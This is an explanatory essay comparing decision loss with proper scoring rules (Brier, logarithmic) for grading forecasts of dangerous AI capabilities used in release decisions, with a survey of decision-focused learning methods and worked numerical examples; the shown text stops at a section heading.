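# Scoring forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities: by the release decision or by proper scoring rules

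## How a capability forecast reaches a release decision, and two ways to score it

A dangerous-capability forecast is a probability that an AI model has, or will have by a given date, a capability that could enable severe harm. Examples include helping an amateur make a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer systems without a person guiding each step. Companies that build the most advanced models have to form a view on this before release, because their safety policies and some laws restrict what they may do with a model based on its capabilities. They often describe this view in a report without giving a number. But a developer who releases a model has acted as if some probability were low enough, and it is fair to ask how good that probability was.

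Since the early 1950s, statisticians have graded probabilities with methods now called proper scoring rules. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, regardless of how the forecast is used. Operations researchers have instead proposed grading a forecast by its decision loss, which is the loss someone incurs after acting on it. The two methods can rank the same forecasters differently.

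### What a release threshold triggers

A release threshold is a limit, set by a developer's policy or by law, that changes what the developer may do with a model that crosses it. Most thresholds describe capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies with capability thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models that cross it, Anthropic plans access controls, protection against model theft, and filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and requires safeguards during development for one that reaches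 "Critical". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the general if-then form: if a risk indicator reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching one.

These rules vary in how tightly they bind a company. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment if a model was far enough below the threshold, or if it was above the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide part unilaterally. California's SB-53 adds some legal force. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note fines of up to $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework, though what counts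 as a violation is legally unclear.

Some thresholds need no forecast. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which a developer can count. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) would use compute thresholds only as a first filter, because computing power is easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capabilities are a better proxy but harder to measure, so someone has to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

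A capability threshold also doesn't specify how sure the developer must be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves this to "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on how well they define the risk they will tolerate. Every company scored below 25%, often because the text used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

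### Three kinds of forecast

Three different predictions go into a release decision, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A present-capability forecast is a probability that a model already meets a threshold, given its test results. It is a forecast even though the fact is already settled, because the developer does not know the fact and the tests are only proxies for it. In OpenAI's framework, some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. OpenAI also treats the capabilities found in a single round of testing as a lower bound, since people with better tools or prompting techniques may later get more out of the model.

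A timing forecast is a probability that some future model will cross a threshold by a given date. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, calls on companies that sign it to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached so far. They may give time ranges or probability distributions, may draw on surveys and pooled forecasts made with other companies, and must state their assumptions. A timing forecast rarely decides a release by itself. It mainly helps companies plan, because a company that expects to cross a threshold next spring needs its safeguards ready by then.

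A harm forecast is a probability that severe harm follows if the company releases the model. Harm requires more than capability, because someone still has to want to misuse the model, get past its safeguards and succeed. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. It counts a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in one incident as severe harm. Other industries set limits directly on the probability of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues think AI is not ready for that, because risk estimates are "still highly unreliable". They advise using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and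 then relying mainly on those thresholds.

Only the first two are dangerous-capability forecasts as defined above. The harm forecast affects the release decision differently, as an estimate of how bad a wrong decision would be.

### The cut-off probability

Take the simplest possible release decision. The developer can release the model without extra safeguards, or hold it back. (Restricting the model counts as holding back; it just costs less.) The model either has the dangerous capability or lacks it. That leaves two ways to go wrong:

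- A false alarm: the developer holds back or restricts a model that lacks the capability. This costs C, in lost revenue and in benefits that users go without.
- A miss: the developer releases, without the required safeguards, a model that has the capability. This costs L.

Correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability that the model has the capability, releasing costs pL in expectation and holding back costs (1 − p)C. Holding back is cheaper when (1 − p)C < pL, which rearranges to

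p > C / (C + L).

The right-hand side is the cut-off probability. With C = 1 and L = 19, it is 1/20, or 0.05. At exactly 5%, releasing the model and holding it back each have an expected loss of 0.95. Above 5%, the developer should hold the model back, even when it is probably harmless. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two losses. It is 0.5 when they are equal and 0.01 when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

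*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for yes-or-no decisions in general. It scales the losses so that a false alarm has a loss of c and a miss has a loss of 1 − c, which makes the best cut-off c. The theorem assumes calibrated forecasts, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. If the events a developer gives a 5% chance actually happen 20% of the time, the developer will apply the right formula and still release models it should have held back.

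L includes the harm forecast. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model leads to a catastrophe with probability 1 in 100, and that the catastrophe is 1,900 times as bad as a false alarm. Then L is 19 and the cut-off is 5%. If the probability of catastrophe is really 1 in 1,000, L falls to 1.9 and the cut-off rises to about 34%. A tenfold error in the harm forecast would be unsurprising in this field, and it can matter as much as anything in the capability forecast.

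### Scoring the forecast afterwards

Decision loss applies these same penalties once it is known whether the model is dangerous. Suppose the cut-off is 5% and the model turns out to be dangerous. If a forecaster said 4%, the developer released the model, and her decision loss is 19. If she said 6% or 60%, the developer held it back, and her decision loss is 0.

A proper scoring rule looks at the number itself. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster can never expect to gain by reporting something other than her true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse in expectation. The two best-known strictly proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not, and let q be the reported probability. Then

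- the Brier score is (y − q)²;
- the logarithmic score is −log q if the event happens and −log(1 − q) if it does not.

In this form, lower scores are better. (Gneiting and Raftery flip the sign and treat scores as rewards, which makes no substantive difference.) According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open grades its users with the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The two scores differ most at the extremes. Someone who reports a probability of zero for an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but an infinite logarithmic score.

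It takes one line to see why the Brier score is strictly proper. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared gap is zero only when q = p. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a teaching note, lists the absolute error |y − q| alongside the other two scores. Its expected value is p + q(1 − 2p), so whenever p is below one half, the forecaster minimizes it by reporting zero. An evaluator graded this way who believed there was a 10% chance of a bioweapons capability would get the best expected score by reporting 0%.

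On the dangerous model above, the Brier scores for reports of 4%, 6% and 60% are 0.92, 0.88 and 0.16, so the first two forecasters score about the same and the third scores far better. By decision loss, the second and third tie and the first does far worse.

Decision loss is itself a proper scoring rule if the developer uses the correct cut-off. An honest report always falls on the correct side of the cut-off, so no other report has a lower expected loss. But every other report on that side has the same expected loss, so the rule is not strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of the zero-one score, which rewards a forecaster when the outcome she thought most likely occurs. For a yes-or-no event, this is decision loss with both kinds of error weighted equally and a cut-off of one half. The contrast is therefore between decision loss and *strictly* proper rules, which score forecasts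 of 6% and 60% differently even when both lead to the same decision.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Gneiting and Raftery point out that a forecaster who always reports the historical average is calibrated by construction, but that such forecasts often lack sharpness. For yes-or-no events, sharpness is how far the forecasts separate one case from another. Suppose four forecasters assess the same 100 models, ten of which have a dangerous capability. One gives every model the same probability. The other three each split the models into two groups of fifty. The mild forecaster's groups contain three and seven dangerous models, while those of the sharp and the overconfident forecasters contain one and nine. The costs are again 1 and 19.

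| Forecaster | Reports | Mean Brier score | Misses | False alarms | Decision loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 10% for all | 0.090 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Mild | 6% for half, 14% for half | 0.088 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Sharp | 2% for half, 18% for half | 0.084 | 1 | 41 | 60 |
| Overconfident | 1% for half, 90% for half | 0.343 | 1 | 41 | 60 |

The first three forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The mild forecaster knows more than the flat one and gets a slightly better Brier score, but all her forecasts stay above the 5% cut-off, so the developer still holds back every model and the loss doesn't fall. The sharp forecaster puts half the models below the cut-off, which reduces the loss by a third. The overconfident forecaster has by far the worst Brier score but ties for the best decision loss, because her errors never put a model on the wrong side of the cut-off.

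### Two senses of "binding"

A threshold might be said to bind in either of two situations, and they have different consequences for scoring.

In a close call, the forecast lies so near the cut-off that a small error flips the action. Choosing the wrong action adds an expected cost of (C + L) times the distance between the true probability and the cut-off. If the truth is 6% and the forecast is 4%, the developer wrongly releases, at an extra expected cost of 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. If the truth is 30% with the same forecast, the extra expected cost is 20 × 0.25 = 5. Errors in close calls therefore flip many decisions but add little cost on average, although any one of them can still end in a miss that costs 19.

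In the other case, the threshold is binding in the strict sense, because the rule forces an action the developer would not have chosen by weighing the costs. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. It slowed work on its Astra model on such grounds in August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). Suppose a rule like that takes effect at a probability of 2%. For a developer with a cut-off of 5%, the rule is binding whenever the forecast falls between 2% and 5%. A developer who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm already has a cut-off of 1%, so the rule never makes it hold back a model it would have released.

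A binding threshold also means that an evaluator can sometimes lower her expected decision loss by misreporting her forecast. Suppose she believes the probability that a model is dangerous is 3%, and the rule holds models back from 2%. The loss is 1 for holding back a safe model and 19 for releasing a dangerous one, so the expected loss is 0.97 if the model is held back and 0.57 if it is released. If her employer grades her by decision loss, she does better to report 1% and get the model released. Under the Brier score, she has no such reason to misreport.

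### The question and four answers to it

Suppose a developer has test results for a set of past models and some knowledge of what those models proved able to do. It wants a procedure that turns the next model's test results into a probability. It must decide whether to train and judge that procedure by the decision loss at the cut-off it will use, or by a strictly proper score, which leaves the decision for later. Training and judging are separate choices, so a developer could fit its forecasts with the Brier score and still audit them by the decision loss of the resulting releases.

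One view is that the developer should use decision loss for both, because the forecast exists to inform the release decision and accuracy that changes no decision has no value. Decision-focused learning takes this view and trains a forecasting model to minimise decision loss instead of prediction error. A second view favours proper scoring rules, because a company, a regulator and a customer can all use the same honest probabilities with different cut-offs, and can keep using them when the consequences of errors change. A third view combines the two, using a proper score to encourage honest probabilities and decision loss to direct effort to where errors have the worst consequences.

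The fourth view is that a forecast should not settle a release decision, however it is scored. Koessler and colleagues come close to this view on harm forecasts. They would let these forecasts inform a release decision but not determine it.

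## The view that forecasts should be trained and scored on the decision

Supporters of decision-focused learning start from the fact that every forecasting model makes mistakes. Perfect predictions would lead to perfect decisions however they were scored. But Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey of the field, that training can minimise error by only one measure at a time. The model with the smallest prediction error is generally not the one that leads to the best decisions. Choosing a measure therefore means choosing which mistakes to accept, and on this view a developer should accept the ones that leave its release decisions unchanged.

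The survey illustrates this with a choice between two items worth 2.5 and 3, with room for only one. Predicting values of 1.5 and 3 leads to the right choice, while predicting 2.5 and 2 leads to the wrong one and a loss of 0.5, even though both predictions have a squared error of 1. A prediction of 0.5 and 3 has a squared error of 4 but still leads to the right choice.

The usual procedure, predict-then-optimise, trains the forecasting model for accuracy and then chooses the action that would be best if the forecast were right. Decision-focused learning keeps both steps but trains the model on the quality of the resulting decision instead.

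### The decision loss in general form

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, gave decision loss the form that most later work uses. They had in mind problems such as finding the shortest route or choosing a portfolio, where the total cost is a sum. Let w be a list of numbers describing an action, such as a 1 for each road taken and a 0 for each road not taken. Let c be the list of true costs, so that c·w (multiply the lists entry by entry and add) is the total cost of the action. Write w*(c) for the cheapest action when the costs are c, and ĉ for the predicted costs. The loss is then

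c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c).

The first term is the decision maker's loss after acting on the prediction. The second is the loss she would have had with perfect foresight. The difference is never negative, and it is zero whenever the prediction led to a best action, however inaccurate the prediction was. Elmachtoub and Grigas call this difference the SPO loss, after the title of their paper.

A release decision is a small case of the same problem, with only two actions. With the costs used so far (1 for a false alarm and 19 for a miss), the true costs of releasing and holding back are (19, 0) if the model is dangerous and (0, 1) if it is not. The formula then gives the decision loss defined earlier.

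Liu (2026) explains in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* that, because the cost is a sum, the decision maker needs to know only the average of each uncertain cost, not its whole distribution. For a release decision, the average costs are 19p and 1 − p, so a single probability, p, is enough.

Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, identify two features of this loss that squared error lacks. The loss stays the same if all the predicted costs are multiplied by ten, because the same action still has the lowest predicted cost, but multiplying all the true costs by ten makes the loss from a wrong decision ten times as large. They conclude that training should aim to get the predicted costs right relative to one another and give more weight to cases where more is at stake. For a release, that means comparing 19p with 1 − p correctly and giving more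 weight to the models that proved dangerous.

Accuracy still matters in this view. Liu shows that the decision loss can't exceed the prediction error times a constant that depends on how far apart the available actions are. A very accurate forecast therefore guarantees good decisions but isn't necessary for them, so supporters of decision-focused learning want to accept prediction errors that don't make decisions worse.

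Decision-based scoring needs a rule for ties. At a forecast of exactly 5%, releasing and holding back look equally good, so the loss depends on which one the developer picks. A forecaster who always said 5% could score very well if ties were resolved in her favour. According to Mandi and colleagues, Elmachtoub and Grigas score her on the worst of the tied actions. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) uses the same kind of tie-breaking rule to rule out trivial solutions.

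### A better fit that picks the worse route

Liu's main example is a driver choosing between two routes. One always costs 1. The cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, which Liu sums up in a single number x between 0 and 8. The driver should switch routes where the expected cost of the uncertain one crosses 1, at around x = 1.

Liu compares two fits to the same data. The least-squares fit explains much more of the variation in cost, but it crosses 1 at x = 4, so a driver who uses it takes the wrong route whenever x is between 1 and 4. The other fit is less accurate overall but crosses 1 in nearly the right place, so a driver who uses it makes near-optimal choices.

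Least squares does badly here because it gives an error at x = 7, where the choice is obvious, the same weight as an equal error at x = 1, where it isn't. Liu adds that observations above x = 4 mostly improve the fit, so someone who wants better decisions should gather data between 0 and 2. Liu also imagines raising the uncertain cost by 5 wherever x is below 1. This is a large change in the data by the usual statistical measures of distance, but the driver's best rule stays the same.

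A developer could have the same problem. Suppose x is a model's score on a test of biological knowledge, and the developer fits a curve to all its past models to predict which are dangerous. The curve might fit the very weak and very strong models well and still cross 5% at the wrong score. Liu constructed the example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens with real data.

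### One training step

Suppose the developer has a record of past models and knows which ones were dangerous. Mandi and colleagues set out decision-focused training as a loop over such cases. One pass might go like this:

1. Predict. From a past model's test results, the forecasting procedure gives a 3% chance that the model is dangerous.
2. Solve for the action. A forecast of 3% is below the 5% cut-off, so the action is to release.
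3. Observe the cost. This model was dangerous. Releasing it costs 19 and holding it back would have cost nothing, so the loss is 19.
4. Pass a gradient back. The training software works out how the loss would change if each adjustable number in the procedure changed slightly, then moves those numbers in the direction that lowers the loss.

The gradient in step 4 is the product of three rates: how fast the loss changes with the action, how fast the action changes with the forecast, and how fast the forecast changes with the procedure's adjustable numbers. The middle rate is zero. If the forecast rises from 3% to 3.1%, the developer still releases the model and the loss is still 19. This makes the product zero, so training on this case leaves the adjustable numbers unchanged, even though this mistake has the largest loss. Under the Brier score, the loss on this case falls steadily as the forecast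 rises, so training would raise the forecast.

In routing, scheduling and any other problem with a finite list of sensible actions, the decision loss is likewise flat almost everywhere and jumps where the best action changes. A developer with a single test score could avoid gradients by trying every possible cut-off score on its past models and keeping the one with the lowest loss. With many test scores and a flexible forecasting model, this search quickly becomes impractical. Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, note that minimising the loss exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

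### Substitutes for the decision loss

Most of the technical work in the field is therefore on surrogates, which are losses that resemble the decision loss but have a useful slope. *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists three desirable properties for a surrogate. It should be low for the same predictions as the real decision loss, it should have a non-zero slope everywhere, and it should be convex (shaped like a bowl, so that training can't get stuck at a point that isn't the lowest). These properties conflict, since a loss that copied the decision loss's flat steps exactly would have no slope on them.

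**SPO+.** The best-known surrogate comes from Elmachtoub and Grigas themselves. For predicted costs ĉ and true costs c it is

2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c) + max over w of (c·w − 2ĉ·w).

This loss is convex and never falls below the decision loss. Up to a factor of two, its slope is w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c). The costs 2ĉ − c have twice the prediction error of ĉ, so the slope is the difference between the best action under the true costs and the best action when the error is doubled. A prediction that only narrowly leads to the right action still gets a penalty.

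For a release with costs of 1 and 19, the formula simplifies to 21 − 40q for a dangerous model and 40q − 1 for a harmless one, where q is the forecast and negative values count as zero. For the dangerous model forecast at 3%, SPO+ is 19.8 and drops by 0.4 for every percentage point added to the forecast, a slope the training software can use to adjust the forecast.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, under certain conditions, minimising SPO+ on average also minimises the decision loss. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, go further and bound how far the decision loss can be from its minimum when SPO+ is close to its own. ("Calibration" in their title refers to this link between two losses, and not to probabilities that match frequencies.)

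One of the conditions in the original proof, as Gupta and Huang note, is that costs are distributed symmetrically around their average. That may be roughly true of travel times, but a model's release costs are either (19, 0) or (0, 1), and here the result fails. If models have a true 10% chance of being dangerous, the developer should hold them back. But the expected SPO+ loss is 4.4 for a forecast of 10% and only 2.0 for a forecast of 2.5%, so training would lower the forecast to 2.5% and the developer would release the models.

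With these costs, SPO+ favours release whenever the true chance is below one half, as if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad. Over most of the range its slope is equally steep for dangerous and harmless models, so it favours whichever outcome is more common. This does no harm when the two errors are equally bad. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that in such a case the decision loss is a count of errors and SPO+ is the hinge loss, a standard tool for training yes-or-no classifiers. A developer with unequal costs shouldn't use SPO+ unmodified, but could use an ordinary hinge loss and multiply the penalty for dangerous models by 19, which puts the cut-off back at 5%.

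Another approach, differentiable optimisation layers, makes the action respond smoothly to the forecast. Mandi and colleagues describe software, such as OptNet and cvxpylayers, that solves an optimisation problem and calculates how the solution would change with the inputs. This works directly when the best action varies continuously. When the best action jumps, the usual fix is to add a small curved penalty to the problem during training.

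In the release example, one can let the developer "release" any fraction r of a model and add a penalty of r² + (1 − r)² to the expected cost. The best fraction for a forecast q is then 0.75 − 5q, or zero once q passes 15%. Raising the forecast from 3% to 4% lowers the fraction from 0.60 to 0.55, which reduces the loss on a dangerous model from 11.4 to 10.45. Unlike SPO+, this version is consistent with the cost ratio, because releasing a smaller fraction lowers the expected loss exactly when the true chance is above 5%. After training, the developer drops the penalty and goes back to releasing the whole model or none of it. Other methods also make the loss change gradually with the forecast, by adding random noise to the forecast many times and averaging the resulting actions.

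**Learned losses.** Shah and colleagues fit the surrogate from data. For each training case, they generate many predictions close to the truth, compute the decision loss of each, and fit a simple convex function to the results. The forecasting model then trains on these functions without having to solve an optimisation problem. Some of the functions weight predicting too high and too low separately, which a developer would want if underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it. The method led to better decisions than training for accuracy on all three resource-allocation problems tested, and beat hand-designed surrogates on two.

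More recent surrogates stay closer to the true loss. For a dangerous model, Gupta and Huang's version stays at 19 up to the cut-off and then slopes down to zero over a short stretch of adjustable width, which the developer sets. They prove that, under mild assumptions and with enough data, training on this loss leads to the best decisions that the chosen family of forecasting models allows, even if every model in the family is wrong. But the loss isn't convex, so training can get stuck.

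Wan and Liu instead rescale the data before training for accuracy. Applied to releases, their loss amounts to a Brier score that counts every dangerous model 19 times. A true 5% chance that a model is dangerous then becomes a training target of 50%, while 2% becomes 28% and 10% becomes 68%, so differences around the cut-off are much larger.

Much of this literature is about computing time, because many of the methods have to solve a routing or scheduling problem for every training case. Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025), in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, reduce this time by solving the problem only periodically and reusing part of the solution in between. Computing time matters little for a release decision, which only requires comparing two numbers.

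### What the benchmarks found

Mandi and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested ten decision-focused methods on seven problems, with ordinary training for accuracy as the baseline. They tuned each method's settings on separate validation data and then ran it ten times from different random starting points. On most problems they measured relative regret, how far the chosen action's result fell short of the best possible result, as a share of that best result.

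The most informative test is a shortest-path problem on a 5 × 5 grid with 40 road segments. The forecasting model is always linear, and it is trained on 1,000 examples and tested on 10,000 new ones. The researchers generated the true costs themselves, using polynomials of degree 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so that they could control how far the true relationship departed from linear.

At degree 1, where the linear model is correct, training for accuracy (the baseline) gave the lowest regret. SPO+ did slightly worse, and the other decision-focused methods did considerably worse. At degree 2, SPO+ and the baseline tied for the lowest regret. From degree 4 up, decision-focused methods had the lowest regret, and at degree 8 nine of the ten beat the baseline.

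The table summarises the six problems on which the researchers compared decision-focused methods with the baseline. (They scored the seventh, which involves picking a subset of items, in a different way.)

| Problem | What the model forecasts | Decision-focused methods against the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest path on a grid | Cost of each road segment | Worse when the linear model is correct; nine of ten better when it is most wrong |
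| Portfolio choice | Asset returns | SPO+ slightly better except when the linear model is correct; four methods worse |
| Paths across video-game maps | Cost of crossing each square, from an image | All eight methods tested were better, by a wide margin |
| Scheduling jobs to save energy | Next day's electricity prices | SPO+ among the best; two ranking-based methods clearly worse |
| Choosing time slots under a capacity limit | Value of each half-hour slot | SPO+ and four others better at every capacity; some others poor |
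| Matching scientific papers | Whether one paper cites another | Only two methods clearly better in two of three versions; regret above 80% for every method |

No method did best on every problem, though SPO+ consistently did well. On the scheduling problem, several of the methods took almost 100 times as long to train as the baseline. In the published version of their paper, Elmachtoub and Grigas report that linear models trained with SPO+ tended to beat random forests, a much more flexible kind of forecasting model, even when the true relationship was far from linear.

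These results support the central claim that when a model can't be right everywhere, it does better if it is trained to avoid the errors that most harm decisions. They also suggest that this advantage shrinks or reverses when the model is correctly specified, in which case decision-focused training also tends to learn more slowly. A developer predicting dangerous capabilities from a handful of test scores probably has a badly misspecified model, which favours decision-focused training.

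I would not carry over the size of the gains, however.

The grid problem has 40 costs to predict, and the larger game maps have hundreds of squares. The baseline does worse as the maps get larger, which Mandi and colleagues attribute to the number of choices that a given prediction error could upset. A release decision involves only one choice. The training data in these problems also include the true cost of every option, which a developer often won't have for its past models.

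### One hundred models

Suppose a developer must decide which of 100 models to release. Fifty have a true 2% chance of having the dangerous capability, and fifty have a true 10% chance. The two errors are still weighted 1 and 19, so the cut-off is 5% and the developer should release only the safer fifty.

Forecaster A gives the two groups 2% and 4%. Forecaster B gives them 4% and 30%.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
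| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast for the 2% group | 2% | 4% |
| Forecast for the 10% group | 4% | 30% |
| Mean squared error against the true chances | 0.0018 | 0.0202 |
| Action | Release all 100 | Hold back the riskier 50 |
| Expected misses | 6 | 1 |
| Expected false alarms | 0 | 45 |
| Expected decision loss | 114 | 64 |

A is exactly right about half the models and six percentage points off on the rest. B is wrong about every model, and her mean squared error is eleven times A's. A also has the better expected Brier score (0.057 against 0.075) and the better logarithmic score. But all of A's errors put models on the wrong side of the cut-off. A developer who follows A's forecasts releases every model and can expect six misses, for an expected loss of 6 × 19 = 114. With B's forecasts, the developer can expect one miss and 45 false alarms, for an expected loss of 19 + 45 = 64, the lowest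 possible even for someone who knew the true chances.

A developer would do better to hold back all 100 models than to follow A's forecasts. It would expect 94 false alarms and a loss of 94, which is 20 less than the loss from following A. Yet someone choosing between the two forecasters by a proper scoring rule would pick A.

The example depends on the cost ratio, and at other ratios A can come out ahead. It also compares average losses. If the models are dangerous independently of one another, there is about an 11% chance that two or fewer of the riskier fifty are dangerous, in which case A's realised loss is lower than B's. So even with 100 known outcomes, scoring by decision loss would sometimes pick the wrong forecaster.

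### Accuracy far from the cut-off

On this view, a forecast's accuracy matters only where it could change the release decision. If an evaluator already knows that a model's chance of being dangerous is well above 5%, finding out whether it is 30% or 60% won't change what the developer does. The same is true of telling 0.1% from 1%. The view therefore holds that effort spent on either distinction is wasted, and that a score rewarding it encourages evaluators to waste more.

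The claim also applies to choosing which models to test. Mandi and colleagues describe a data-collection method that gathers a new observation only when the predicted costs are nearly tied. A developer using this method would have its biologists and security experts test the models whose forecasts are near 5%, and accept rough guesses about the rest.

Nearness to the cut-off isn't quite the right test, though, because the largest losses on average come from forecasts on one side of the cut-off when the true chance is far over on the other. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues warn that small errors near a decision boundary can flip the action and cause a large loss. That is true of a single release, where the realised loss can be 19, but errors in close calls add little on average. Forecaster A's mistake on the riskier models, whose true chance is five points above the cut-off, adds 1.0 each, or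 50 in total, which is the entire gap between her and B.

A developer who accepts this view should therefore test most where the evidence is thin enough that a reassuring forecast might be badly wrong. A forecast of 3% based on two quick tests calls for more testing than one of 4.9% based on fifty careful ones. A test that could only move a forecast from 30% to 60% isn't worth running for the release decision, however much it would improve the Brier score.

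## The view that forecasts should be scored by proper rules and serve any threshold

Supporters of strictly proper scoring rules want one forecast to serve all its users, who may include a regulator, an insurer and a hospital buying access to the model. They also want it to stay useful when a new harm forecast changes the developer's own cut-off. A test that could only move a forecast from 30% to 60% would not affect the decision of a developer with a cut-off of 5%, but it could affect the decision of anyone with a cut-off of 40%.

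On this view, forecasting and deciding are separate jobs. The evaluator reports the most accurate probability she can, and users compare it with their own cut-offs. A procedure trained on decision loss at a 5% cut-off only has to put models on the right side of 5%. If the consequences of a wrong decision change, the developer has to retrain it, and other users can't treat its output as an accurate probability.

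### The same forecasters at a different cost ratio

In the example of 100 models, fifty have a true 2% chance of being dangerous and fifty have a true 10% chance. Forecaster A gives the two groups 2% and 4%, while forecaster B gives them 4% and 30%. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is 114 for A and 64 for B.

If a miss is only four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/5, or 20%. Both of A's forecasts are below it, so the developer releases every model and expects six misses, for a loss of 6 × 4 = 24. With B, the developer holds back the fifty models forecast at 30%, whose true chance is only 10%. It expects one miss and 45 false alarms, for a loss of 4 + 45 = 49. The ranking has reversed, and a developer who had chosen B at the old ratio would now lose about twice as much as with A.

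Across all possible cut-offs, B is the better forecaster only in one band:

| Cut-off | How many times worse a miss is | Better forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 2% | More than 49 | Tie: both lead to holding back every model |
| 2% to 4% | 24 to 49 | A |
| 4% to 10% | 9 to 24 | B |
| 10% to 30% | 2.3 to 9 | A |
| Above 30% | Less than 2.3 | Tie: both lead to releasing every model |

### Proper scores as averages over cut-offs

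A table like this is close to what a proper scoring rule computes. For a yes-or-no event, every proper score is a weighted average of decision losses at different cut-offs.

To derive this for the Brier score, let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c, which makes the cut-off c. (For a cut-off of 5%, these are the old costs of 1 and 19 divided by 20.) Take a dangerous model with a forecast of q. A developer with a cut-off below q holds it back and loses nothing. A developer with a cut-off above q releases it and loses 1 − c. Adding up the losses over all cut-offs and doubling the total gives

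2 ∫ (1 − c) dc, from c = q to 1, which is (1 − q)².

For a harmless model, the developers who lose are those with cut-offs below q, who hold it back at a cost of c. The doubled total is

2 ∫ c dc, from c = 0 to q, which is q².

These are the two cases of the Brier score. Dividing each loss by c(1 − c) before adding them up gives the logarithmic score. The integrals then become ∫ dc/c from q to 1, which is −log q, and ∫ dc/(1 − c) from 0 to q, which is −log(1 − q).

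Flores and colleagues trace this result to a 1966 paper by Shuford and co-authors, and credit Schervish (1989) with interpreting it as a mixture of decisions. Their main theorem on the Brier score leaves out the factor of two, which doesn't affect any ranking. Other proper scores weight the cut-offs differently. Strictly proper scores give some weight to every range of cut-offs, while decision loss puts all the weight on one cut-off.

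The two camps therefore disagree about how much weight to give losses at each threshold. A developer that is sure of its threshold has little reason to care about losses at other thresholds, but one that is unsure, or that publishes forecasts for others to use, should spread the weight across a range of them.

The Brier score spreads its weight evenly across all cut-offs. Those between 90% and 95% count as much as those between 5% and 10%, though hardly anyone would release a model that was 90% likely to be dangerous. Cut-offs below 10% get only a tenth of the weight, yet anyone who thinks a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm needs a cut-off in that range. The logarithmic score is better for these low cut-offs. Among cut-offs between 1% and 99%, it puts 26% of its weight below 10%, compared with 9% for the Brier score.

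This explains why A has the better Brier score. B's mean squared error against the true chances is 0.0202, of which 0.0200 comes from cut-offs between 10% and 30%. All of A's 0.0018 comes from cut-offs between 4% and 10%. A developer with a cut-off of 5% could fairly object that B scores worse because of decisions the developer will never face. The logarithmic score still favours A, but by less, with B's excess over a perfect forecaster under four times A's, compared with eleven times under the Brier score.

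Strictly proper scores can also rank forecasters differently. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) compares two perfectly calibrated forecasters on ten events. The first gives five events a 20% chance and the other five an 80% chance. The second is certain, and right, about four events and gives the other six a 50% chance. The second has the better Brier score (0.15 against 0.16), but the first is narrowly ahead on the spherical score, another strictly proper rule. The rankings differ because the second forecaster leads to smaller losses at cut-offs below one third or above two thirds, the first leads to smaller losses in between, and the spherical score gives the middle more weight than the Brier score does. Choosing a strictly proper score therefore still involves choosing how much weight to give decision-makers with different cut-offs.

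### Calibration and swap regret

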